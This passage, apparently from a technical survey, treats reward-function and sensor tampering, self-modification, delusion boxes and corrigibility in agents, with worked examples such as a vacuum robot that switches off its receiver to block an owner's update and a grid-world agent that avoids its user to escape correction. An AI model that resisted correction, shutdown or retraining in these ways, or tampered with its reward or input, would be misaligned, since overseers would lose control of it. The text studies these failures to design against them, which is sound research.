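Theorem 16 requires a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to an agent that falls slightly short. Their $\varepsilon$-optimiser starts out by choosing an action whose Q-value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss in value from then on can be as large as

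$$\min\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr).$$

If the policy at step $t$ loses $\delta$ from that point on, the loss discounted back to the start is $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's initial choice can lose at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta\le\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives Theorem 16 with a simpler proof than the original.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner accepts any plan whose value is within 0.1 of the best. It could install a program that sweeps for 39 steps and then idles forever. Discounted to today, the lost sweeping is worth $0.9^{39}\times 6$, just under 0.1, so the robot accepts the plan. Measured from the fortieth step, the loss is the full 6. A robot that cannot modify itself and stays within 0.1 of the best in every situation never loses more than 0.1.

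This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent decays this way. They also note that the loss doesn't matter to someone who really cares 60 times less about what happens 39 steps later. But designers often discount because long horizons are hard to compute, and then the loss does matter. A shorter horizon makes the loss worse, because a lower $\gamma$ makes the bound grow faster.

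Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous than failing to choose the best successor, which causes errors that accumulate. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to $\varepsilon$ at each step, it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and this bound does not grow with time. With an error of 0.01 a step, the vacuum cleaner loses at most 0.2. Wrong beliefs about the environment have a similar effect, because a perfect optimiser still chooses the best successors according to its slightly wrong beliefs.

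### From Gödel machines to current-reward agents

Stephen Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. Theorem 16 formalizes that argument. The mechanism behind the theorem is older. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, while designing agents that can rewrite all their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, which is what current-reward evaluation means here.

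The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* starts with a program that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial code and utility function. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. It therefore can't adopt a new utility function just because the new function would score the change highly.

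Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, applied the idea to agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that optimises perfectly but no computer could run. Their agents can change their own code, and the environment can read that code but not write to it. At each step the agent adopts the program with the highest value. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, pointed out that Orseau and Ring had not specified what happens when several programs tie.

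Hibbard's own recursion gives a policy $\pi$ the value

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad \langle a',\pi'\rangle=\pi(h),$$

where $a'$ is the next action and $\pi'$ is the policy that takes over after it. The function $u$ never changes and the successor $\pi'$ acts, so this is the realistic recursion in different notation. His Proposition 4 states that the optimal policy always chooses itself as its successor. Suppose it did not, because switching to some $\pi'$ was strictly better. Then switching would also be strictly better after at least one possible observation. Subtracting the utility that both have in common leaves the claim that $\pi'$ makes a better choice at that point than the optimal policy does, which is impossible, because the optimal policy already makes the best choice.

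Hibbard assumes that an agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better, on the grounds that no agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Schmidhuber's machine follows the same rule. Everitt and colleagues removed this assumption, which let their theorem cover every optimal policy. They observe that Hibbard's result would also hold for ignorant agents, which suggests that the result depends largely on the tie-breaking rule.

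An agent following the realistic recursion has to predict what its successor will do, which is harder than it looks in the equation. The equation assumes that $\pi_{k+1}$ is available to the agent, and Everitt and colleagues list relaxing the assumption that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do as a next step. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that logic limits how far a system can reason about itself. If the agent's way of reasoning about possible successors is too powerful, it becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but an agent whose reasoning is too weak cannot approve obviously good ones.

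The 2021 paper moves current-reward evaluation into a Markov decision process. In the notation of the enlarged state, $\theta_k$ is the channel's condition at step $k$. A standard agent planning at that step maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_t)$, while a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_k)$. The current-reward agent may contradict itself when $\theta$ changes, which is called time inconsistency. For example, it might spend an hour moving objects into a room and then, under a new reward function, spend the next hour moving them out.

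Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of current-reward agent by how they treat time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for it in planning by predicting which reward functions its later versions will have and what they will do as a result. Everitt and colleagues note that the 2016 paper called this kind of agent realistic. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its future actions. This corresponds to the ignorant recursion, although the idea came from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need to predict later reward functions, so it can be the simpler of the two to build.

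### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its reward at each step is

$$\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Two tiles in the grid each hold a reward parameter, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the agent flips a parameter by stepping on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the initial parameters reward rocks. If the agent walks over the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both parameters. The designers assume that the agent will neither detour around the user nor step on the parameter tiles. Doing either counts as reward-function tampering.

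An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to $+1$ and then gathers rocks and diamonds. It observes more reward this way than it could have under either the wrong reward function or the right one.

An optimal TI-considering agent avoids the parameter tiles, as expected from Theorem 16. It also avoids the user, because it predicts that a corrected version of itself would gather diamonds, which its current reward function penalizes. It therefore takes a longer route and gathers rocks, preserving a reward function that is wrong.

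An optimal TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. The user stands on its shortest route, and the agent doesn't go around because it plans as if it will still be gathering rocks afterwards. After the user's correction, its current reward function rewards diamonds, so it gathers those instead. It doesn't visit the parameter tiles, because that would take extra steps and gain nothing under its current reward function.

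The last result depends partly on the layout. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek out correction, so it would have bypassed the user if the shortest route had led elsewhere. It would also have crossed a parameter tile that lay on its route. If two routes were equally short and only one went by the user, the recursion would assign them the same value, and the outcome would depend on how the agent breaks ties.

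The TI-considering agent tampers, by the paper's definition, when it avoids the user. This does not contradict Theorem 16, which shows that the agent's later versions act well according to the original function but does not cover how they treat someone who wants to change it. Under the assumptions of the 2021 paper, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. A certificate based on the realistic recursion can therefore rule out self-serving rewrites but not interference with the owner's corrections.

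### Correction and accidental damage

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner is about to send the winter update, which rewards the robot for standing idle. During the step in which the update arrives, the robot can either sweep or switch off its receiver instead. Under the realistic recursion, accepting the update is worth $0.6+0=0.6$, because the updated robot will do nothing that the current routine rewards. Switching off the receiver is worth $0+0.9\times 6=5.4$, so the robot blocks the update. Under the ignorant recursion, accepting the update is worth 6 and blocking it is worth 5.4, so the robot keeps sweeping and the update goes through.

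Suppose that, instead of the update, a power surge will scramble the reward routine and leave the robot idle. The robot can spend the step unplugging itself from its charger rather than switching off its receiver. All four numbers stay the same. The realistic robot unplugs itself and keeps its routine intact, while the ignorant robot keeps sweeping until the surge scrambles its routine.

The robot that resists damage therefore also resists correction, because both replace its reward function with one that leads to worse behaviour as judged by its current one. The recursion contains nothing else that could distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it is more important that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. The second seems to matter more for a robot whose first reward function is almost certainly wrong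 in some way, since an owner can repair a scrambled routine but may not be able to update a robot that has switched off its receiver.

The hedonistic robot is no more dependable in this respect. It would accept the winter update because the new routine will give it a reward of 1 per step for standing idle. It would oppose an update that makes reward harder to earn, as the robot with the rigged channel did.

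The realistic recursion causes further problems when the designer wants the agent to keep changing. If an agent is supposed to learn its utility function gradually from people, any further learning moves it away from the goal as judged by its initial function, so it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. Designers also make agents explore by trying apparently inferior actions, so that they don't get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. These trials lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop making them. Everitt and colleagues list both problems alongside resistance to correction.

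The ignorant recursion has a different drawback. Because the agent plans as if its reward function will never change, it can't prepare for an update, even an expected one. It may spend the afternoon piling up rocks that it will have to clear away in the evening. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that learn the intended reward function from data the user provides. These agents can plan for several possible updates at once without resisting them, but they may ignore an update that they wrongly judge to be uninformative.

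The claims about both kinds of current-reward agent also assume that changing the reward function does not directly affect the world. A causal diagram represents this assumption as a missing arrow. Which of the recursions a training algorithm implements is a separate question.

### Tampering with percepts

All of these results concern changes to the function that scores the future. In the 2016 paper's chess example, the program's initial utility function returns the reward contained in the latest percept. A realistic version of the program won't reset that function to the constant 1, because its successor would then stop trying to win. But it might alter the chessboard software so that every percept contains a reward of 1. The utility function would be unchanged, but it would give every future step the maximum score of 1. Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem does not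 rule this out.

The result for the vacuum cleaner therefore depends on what the analyst takes to be the robot's utility function. If it is the firmware routine, which the robot applies to the predicted state of the floor, rewriting the routine is worth 0 under the realistic recursion. If it is an instruction to add up the numbers the firmware sends, rewriting the firmware changes only a percept and leaves the instruction intact, so the realistic value of tampering is again $0.9\times 10=9$. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent fits the second description, so replacing the hedonistic recursion with the realistic one does not remove its incentive to tamper. The designer has to give the agent access to the reward function itself and have the agent use it to score predicted states.

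Even that is not enough if the function reads a sensor. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give agents a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent change its observations however it likes. They argue that agents that seek reward, goals or correct predictions will all use the box, and that only an agent that seeks knowledge will behave as intended.

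Hibbard restates their argument for the reward-seeking agent in terms of its belief $P$ that the box exists. Using the box yields an average reward of at least $P$, since the box always delivers the maximum of 1. Without it, the agent gets at most $rP+(1-P)$, where $r$ is the average reward it can earn honestly if the box exists. For a vacuum cleaner with $r=0.6$, using the box is better once $P$ exceeds $1/1.4$, or about 71%. Exploring makes the agent more certain that the box exists, so it ends up using the box. Hibbard adds that the argument isn't a complete proof.

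His own remedy is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his two examples, an agent can observe a switch and earns 1 when it correctly guesses the switch's next setting and 0 otherwise. The switch keeps its setting for three steps out of four and takes a random one on the fourth. An agent that watches the switch guesses right on the predictable steps and half the time on the others, for an average of $0.75+0.25\times 0.5=0.875$. An agent that uses the delusion box can no longer see the switch, so it guesses right only half the time and averages 0.5. The box lets it choose what it observes, but its utility depends on the switch's setting in its model, so using the box only lowers its average utility, by 0.375 a step.

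Hibbard offers this as an example and does not prove that a broad class of agents would behave the same way. The designer must also describe the switch before the agent learns its model, and well enough for the agent to find the switch in that model. The protection comes entirely from the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so its utility function would give it no reason to avoid the box.

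## Ruling out incentives from causal structure

The comparison of the three recursions relied on exact numbers, such as a reward of 0.6 per step and a discount factor of 0.9. Designers of real machines rarely have such numbers, but they often know what can affect what. For example, a designer may know that a vacuum cleaner can write to its firmware, but that the firmware cannot move dust by itself. Everitt and colleagues show that such knowledge is sometimes enough to rule out a tampering incentive.

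### Diagrams and the path rule

Their tool is the causal influence diagram, which draws a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, diamond utility nodes for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable may causally affect the other. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable the arrow comes from when it acts. The agent's policy can depend only on variables linked in this way.

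For the robot that can rewrite its firmware, the action $A_1$ affects both the state of the floor $S_2$ and the firmware $\theta_2$, and each of these affects the reward $R_2$. Two paths therefore lead from the action to the reward:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\theta_2\to R_2.$$

The owner wants the robot's actions to affect its reward through the floor. The robot may have an incentive to tamper because its actions can also affect the reward through the firmware.

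The path rule is that influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal only if $X$ lies on a directed path from a decision node to a utility node. This follows from the definition of an incentive, because the agent cannot change $X$ if no path leads to it from a decision, and changing $X$ cannot raise the quantity the agent maximises if no path leads from $X$ to a utility node.

Another rule covers variables that affect utility only through the agent's later decisions. Suppose the robot steers by a camera, while a separate dust sensor determines its reward. The camera picture affects the reward only because the robot looks at it before deciding where to sweep. The robot's only possible reason to influence the picture is then to make it more informative about something else, such as where the dust is. It may therefore have a reason to wipe the lens, but not to hold a photograph of a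 clean floor in front of the camera.

A causal diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one variable *may* depend on another. The diagram of the vacuum cleaner also fits a robot whose routine already gives the maximum reward in every state, and which therefore has nothing to gain from a rewrite. It also fits a robot whose firmware rejects every attempt to change it.

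A value calculation can show that an incentive is present and how large it is. Rewriting the firmware was worth 9 and sweeping forever was worth 6, but only for one set of numbers. A missing causal path rules out the incentive for every discount factor, reward scale and skill level, so the designer does not have to argue that tampering would be slow or would usually fail. It therefore makes sense to look for missing paths first, then calculate values for the paths that remain.

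Neither causal diagrams nor Bellman recursions protect against a bad model. If an analyst leaves the firmware out of the diagram, the tampering path disappears, just as leaving it out of the recursion made tampering look like an idle step. The analyst has to justify every missing arrow, because each one assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another.

Diagrams also explain why the two kinds of current-reward agent treat their firmware differently. Both score the future with the present function $\theta_1$, so no arrow leads from $\theta_2$ straight to a reward. But the firmware still determines what the robot does next. A TI-considering agent, which predicts its successors' behaviour, has a diagram with a separate decision-maker for each step, and this diagram contains the path

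$$A_1\to\theta_2\to A_2\to S_3\to R_3.$$

The agent may therefore want to control $\theta_2$ so that it can control its successor. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all later actions using its current reward function. Its diagram has only one decision-maker and no path from $\theta_2$ to any reward, so the path rule excludes the incentive. This diagram describes the agent's objective rather than what will happen, since the later actions will actually follow whatever reward function is in place at the time.

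### Three missing arrows

Everitt and colleagues need up to three assumptions for these results, each of which removes arrows from the diagram.

Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if anyone else can read it. They give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose that a neighbour can read the vacuum cleaner's firmware over the wireless network and will keep the window shut if the firmware contains a quiet routine. The robot can spend one unrewarded step installing that routine, after which no more dust comes in. Under the ignorant recursion, the rewrite is now worth $0+0.9\times 10=9$ by the current routine, compared with 6 for sweeping. Without the neighbour, the same rewrite was worth 5.4. The new path, $A_1\to\theta_2\to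 S_3\to R_3$, does not pass through any later decision, so planning as a TI-ignoring agent does not remove it.

The reward function must also be uninformative, meaning that it gives no information about how the world will develop beyond what the state and action give. Otherwise an agent might change its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. For example, an owner who is at home may notice and reverse any change to the firmware, and may also bring dust into the hall. A TI-considering robot could make a trivial change, wait to see whether anybody reverses it, and then sweep the hall if somebody does or the bedroom if nobody does. A TI-ignoring robot can avoid this incentive by planning as though it will never see its later reward functions, because it then expects to learn nothing from them.

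Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the score the agent uses it to give a future step depends only on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward function then in force. An owner who wants up-to-date firmware might break this assumption by adding a bonus for every step on which the newest version is installed. This gives the robot a reason to install updates, including forged ones with a high version number. The instruction to add up whatever numbers the firmware sends is a more extreme case, because it restores the direct path from the firmware to the reward.

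The earlier conclusion relies on all three assumptions to show that a TI-considering agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function except to preserve it. For a TI-ignoring agent, privacy and state-basedness are enough to rule out any instrumental goal for the reward function. If the agent is uncertain about how the world works, the result for TI-considering agents also requires that certain arrows between the unknown laws of the environment and the reward function be absent from the causal graph.

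Everitt and colleagues admit that many situations will not fully satisfy these assumptions. Privacy is probably the hardest to guarantee, because engineers read a system's code and treat the system differently depending on what they find.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent cannot plan for a change in its reward function, even one it expects. An alternative is to treat the owner's updates as the output of a learning process, and design that process so that the agent's actions do not change what it can expect to learn.

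Everitt and colleagues describe two designs. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the user's intended reward function, which is an unknown fact about the user, and treats the user's instructions and corrections as evidence about it. In the diagram, the intended function has an arrow to the reward, but the instructions and corrections affect the reward only through the agent's decisions. If they satisfy versions of the same three assumptions, the agent's only possible reason to influence them is to make them more informative. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the agent goes straight to a user it knows to be trustworthy, finds out what the user wants and then gathers diamonds.

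An agent that wants information might still forcefully interrogate the user. The design also depends heavily on the assumed link between what users say and what they want. The designer has to specify this link, and the agent can't correct it from data because it never observes the intended reward. One proposal models the user as approximately rational, which may be reasonable for a genuine instruction but is a poor model of an update that the agent has forged.

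The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer chooses a harmless policy, such as staying on the dock, and the robot maximises the reward function that its owner would have given it if it had followed that policy. Forging an update gains the robot nothing, because it does not change what the owner would have installed then. Blocking the winter update also gains it nothing if the owner would have sent that update to a docked robot too. If the owner's habits are stable, the robot can learn to predict such updates from experience, so the designer does not have to specify what each update means. But the robot may ignore a correction that its own behaviour prompted. If the owner changes its routine because it scratched the floor, the robot can reason that the owner would not have made that change if it had stayed docked.

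Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give precise definitions of the property that both designs aim for. A learning process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ once a complete history $h$ of actions and observations is available. Let $\mu$ range over the possible environments and let $\xi$ be the agent's prior belief about them. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule $\eta$, linking environments to reward functions, such that

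$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the environment determines which reward function is correct, and the history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that from any point on, the learned reward function, averaged over the histories a policy might produce, is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect its own evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction.

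Their main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. A child who learns to value banking will get a reward of 10, and one who learns to value medicine will get 1. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child does not know which career they will name, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father will certainly say "doctor", the child can determine the reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

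Now suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever reward function the child ends up with. Asking her yields $10-1=9$ and asking the father yields 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have given 1 more reward under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses an action that is worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the optimal agent does choose such an action.

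A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The reward still goes to a white win half the time and a black win half the time, so the expected reward function is unchanged. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

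Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid using Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. Money lay one step north of the start, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope lay one step south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave each career a weight of one half. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, because learning the answer would have lowered the value it was maximising. It went straight to the money, for a nominal value of $0.5\times 10-0.1=4.9$, although its true reward as a doctor was −0.1. An agent with a counterfactual version of the learning process took the stethoscope and received a reward of 0.9.

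The counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to an instruction to maximise the reward function that would have been written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so to make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle in advance what will count as feedback. This is difficult if the first version is likely to contain mistakes. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but ignores possible changes to that process when it plans. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing the process with one that simply outputs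 the current reward function.

### Influence hidden in the updating rule

Direct learning represents the intended reward function as a fact beyond the agent's reach. Armstrong (2020), in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, argues that this can hide an agent's influence without removing it. A machine needs bridging assumptions that determine which behaviour is evidence of which preference, because a person's preferences are not simply facts it can observe. A customer who keeps going back to a restaurant for the hot pot probably likes the dish, but the visits are much weaker evidence if the customer owes money to the mobster who owns the restaurant.

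Suppose an AI is initially undecided between providing cake and death, and updates according to what its programmer says. If death is easier to provide, the AI has a reason to trick the programmer into saying "death", even though the process looks like ordinary learning. The same behaviour is optimal for a fixed reward function that rewards cake if the programmer says "cake" and death if the programmer says "death". No learning takes place under that description, so there is no learning process to rig. A designer cannot simply ban reward functions of this form, because an AI surgeon that may operate only with the patient's consent has a similar reward function. The surgeon also has a reason to talk the patient into saying yes.

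Armstrong then considers an AI that does all its updating correctly. People normally refuse heroin if they are asked beforehand, but normally want more if they are given it and then asked. If the AI has learned both facts and assumes that people know their own reward function and try to communicate it, it has to find a reward function that fits both answers. One candidate makes heroin bad for people who are asked first and good for people who are forced to take it before anyone asks. The best policy under that function is to force heroin on people without asking.

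Armstrong was responding to Rohin Shah, who had defended assistance games, a design in which an AI learns a human's fixed but unknown reward function by interacting with them. Shah replied that he had claimed only that the optimal policy in such a game does not rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior. He agreed that a bad prior or updating rule would lead to bad behaviour, and that updating on the assumption that humans are rational would probably be unsafe. Armstrong accepted that he had misread Shah.

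The two positions are compatible, and together they limit what we can certify from a missing arrow. An assistance game has no arrow from the AI's actions to the reward function, because the game's definition excludes one. The AI can still choose which evidence it creates. Whether that evidence leads it to what the person wanted depends on the bridging assumptions. The designer supplies these assumptions, and we can't check them with a diagram or a value recursion.

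### Tampering with the input

None of these designs prevents an agent from feeding its reward function false information. Let $\theta^O$ be the relation between the room and the sensor's readings, which changes when the robot tapes over the sensor, and let $O$ be the reading. The diagram then contains the path

$$A_1\to\theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2.$$

The delusion box of Ring and Orseau is the general form of this problem. At each step the agent sends the world an action and a small program $d$. The world produces an observation $o^e$, but the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other. An agent that maximises reward has the box report a reward of 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it can still see the world. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations has the box produce the shortest sequence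 that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations has the box produce something predictable. The last two agents can then no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have no protection against the box either.

If a robot steers by the same camera that supplies its reward function, covering the lens makes it worse at finding its way around. Everitt and colleagues point out that this partly offsets the incentive to tamper, and that the offset disappears if the reward function has its own sensor. Adding a separate camera as a safety measure could therefore strengthen the incentive, because the robot could cover that camera and still see where it is going.

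One remedy is a history-based reward function, which depends on the whole record of actions and observations instead of only the latest observation. Suppose the robot holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. The latest image shows a clean floor, but the record includes the robot fetching the photograph. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. This removes the incentive to deceive the sensor, but a designer who knew such a policy could program the robot to follow it directly. A useful function would have to reward success however the robot achieved it, and Everitt and colleagues don't claim to know how to build one. History-based rewards also fail to prevent reward-function tampering, because the original function no longer determines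 the reward once the agent has replaced it.

Another remedy, proposed by Hibbard, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs by defining utility over its learned model of the world. In his other example, the agent must use two visible switches to guess the setting of a third that it never sees. It avoids the delusion box because false readings would make its guesses worse, which is also why the agent that watches its switch directly avoids it. The argument requires the model to represent the box correctly, since an agent that mistook the box's output for the real switches would not expect to lose anything by using it.

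In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about priorities, but a model can be accurate enough for everyday work and still be wrong about the one device that controls the agent's input.

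Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with belief-based rewards could also tamper with the predictive model that produces its beliefs. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour, even though the room had not changed. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, possibly by resisting further training. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal for the model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

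Belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may be able to bring about beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because its beliefs cannot contain information that its history lacks. Everitt and colleagues propose combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring current-reward evaluation. If both conditions hold, the agent then has no instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function or its input.

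Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, leave the sensor as it is and restrict the agent's actions instead. Their agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function $u$. It has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, including any effect of a tampered sensor. $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, which the agent derives from its prior $C(u)$ over utility functions. The value of an action is

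$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[u(s)\mid s,r\bigr],$$

where the last factor is the utility that the agent expects $s$ to have once it has observed $r$.

Learning about $u$ does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. After observing $r$ in state $s$, the agent rules out every utility function that gives $s$ any other value, so the expected utility of $s$ is $r$. The agent is therefore equivalent to one that maximises observed reward, and it will tamper for the same reason.

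Everitt and Hutter then allow only those actions for which $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state that might result. Under this constraint, the evidence that the agent expects to receive leaves its beliefs about $u$ unchanged on average, a condition closely related to unriggability. The value becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the observed reward. The agent can still learn from the reward that it actually receives. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

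The chess example shows how the constraint prevents tampering without the designer having to list which actions count as tampering. The agent can reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It believes with probability 2/3 that losing is worth −1 and with probability 1/3 that losing is worth 1. Without the constraint, it can lose, jam its sensor at 1, and conclude that losing must have been the goal, for a value of 1. The constraint forbids this because the agent would be certain to observe a reward of 1 that it considers only 1/3 likely to be the true utility. Losing with an untampered sensor is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(1)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

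Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, ten candidate utility functions and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary agent always chose a state where a false sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only honest states.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not address whether an agent could weaken the constraint at one step and benefit later. It also assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree exactly whenever the sensor reports the true reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much a small mismatch would matter. The constraint permits some tampering. For example, the agent may jam the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because it expected a 0 there anyway. It has no incentive to do this, but the constraint would not stop it from doing so by accident. One of the candidate utility functions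 might also define utility as whatever the sensor reports. Such a function fits every reading, true or false, so the evidence never counts against it. An agent that gave it enough weight would again have an incentive to tamper.

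## Finding which objective the training algorithm optimises

A certificate needs a stated objective, but a designer usually has only a training algorithm, which is a rule for adjusting the agent after each step and doesn't specify what the finished agent will maximise. This hardly matters in an ordinary Markov decision process, because the standard algorithms are all designed to find the same optimal policies. But when something comes between the agent and the world, two algorithms that produce the same behaviour on every textbook problem may produce agents that differ in whether they disable an off switch.

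### Four objectives for modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied interference with the agent's actions, such as a supervisor overriding a dangerous command or a worn motor failing to respond. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the machine executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary process, that probability is $\pi(s,a)$. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

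Four objectives that coincide in an ordinary process now separate:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Reward maximisation:}\quad &\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\textstyle\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\,\Big|\,\pi'\Bigr]\\
\text{Bellman optimality:}\quad &Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\
\text{Virtual policy value:}\quad &Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s')}\,Q(s',a')\\
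\text{Empirical policy value:}\quad &Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_A(\pi,s')}\,Q(s',a')
\end{aligned}$$

In the last three equations, the policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each state. They differ only in the next action $a'$, which is the best available action in the second line, the action the policy would choose in the third, and the action the machine would actually execute in the fourth.

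Reward maximisation is based on the total reward each policy brings in, so its solution is optimal with the modifications included. The Bellman optimality equation does not contain $P_A$, so its solution is the optimal policy for a world without modifications, even if the agent was supervised throughout training. The virtual policy value has the same solution as the Bellman equation. The empirical policy value falls between these two cases, because it includes modifications at later steps but treats the present action as certain to be executed.

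An agent can respond to modifications by steering towards states where they constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or by shaping its policy to avoid triggering them. Reward maximisation creates an incentive for both responses, the empirical policy value creates one only for the first, and the other two objectives create neither.

Each objective has a matching algorithm. Q-learning moves its estimate for the executed action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa instead uses the value of a next action drawn from the current policy. When actions are modified, Sarsa has two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws a fresh action from the policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the action the machine executes next. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the Bellman optimality solution if the agent keeps trying every action in every state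 and its learning rates shrink suitably. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its policy also gradually stops exploring.

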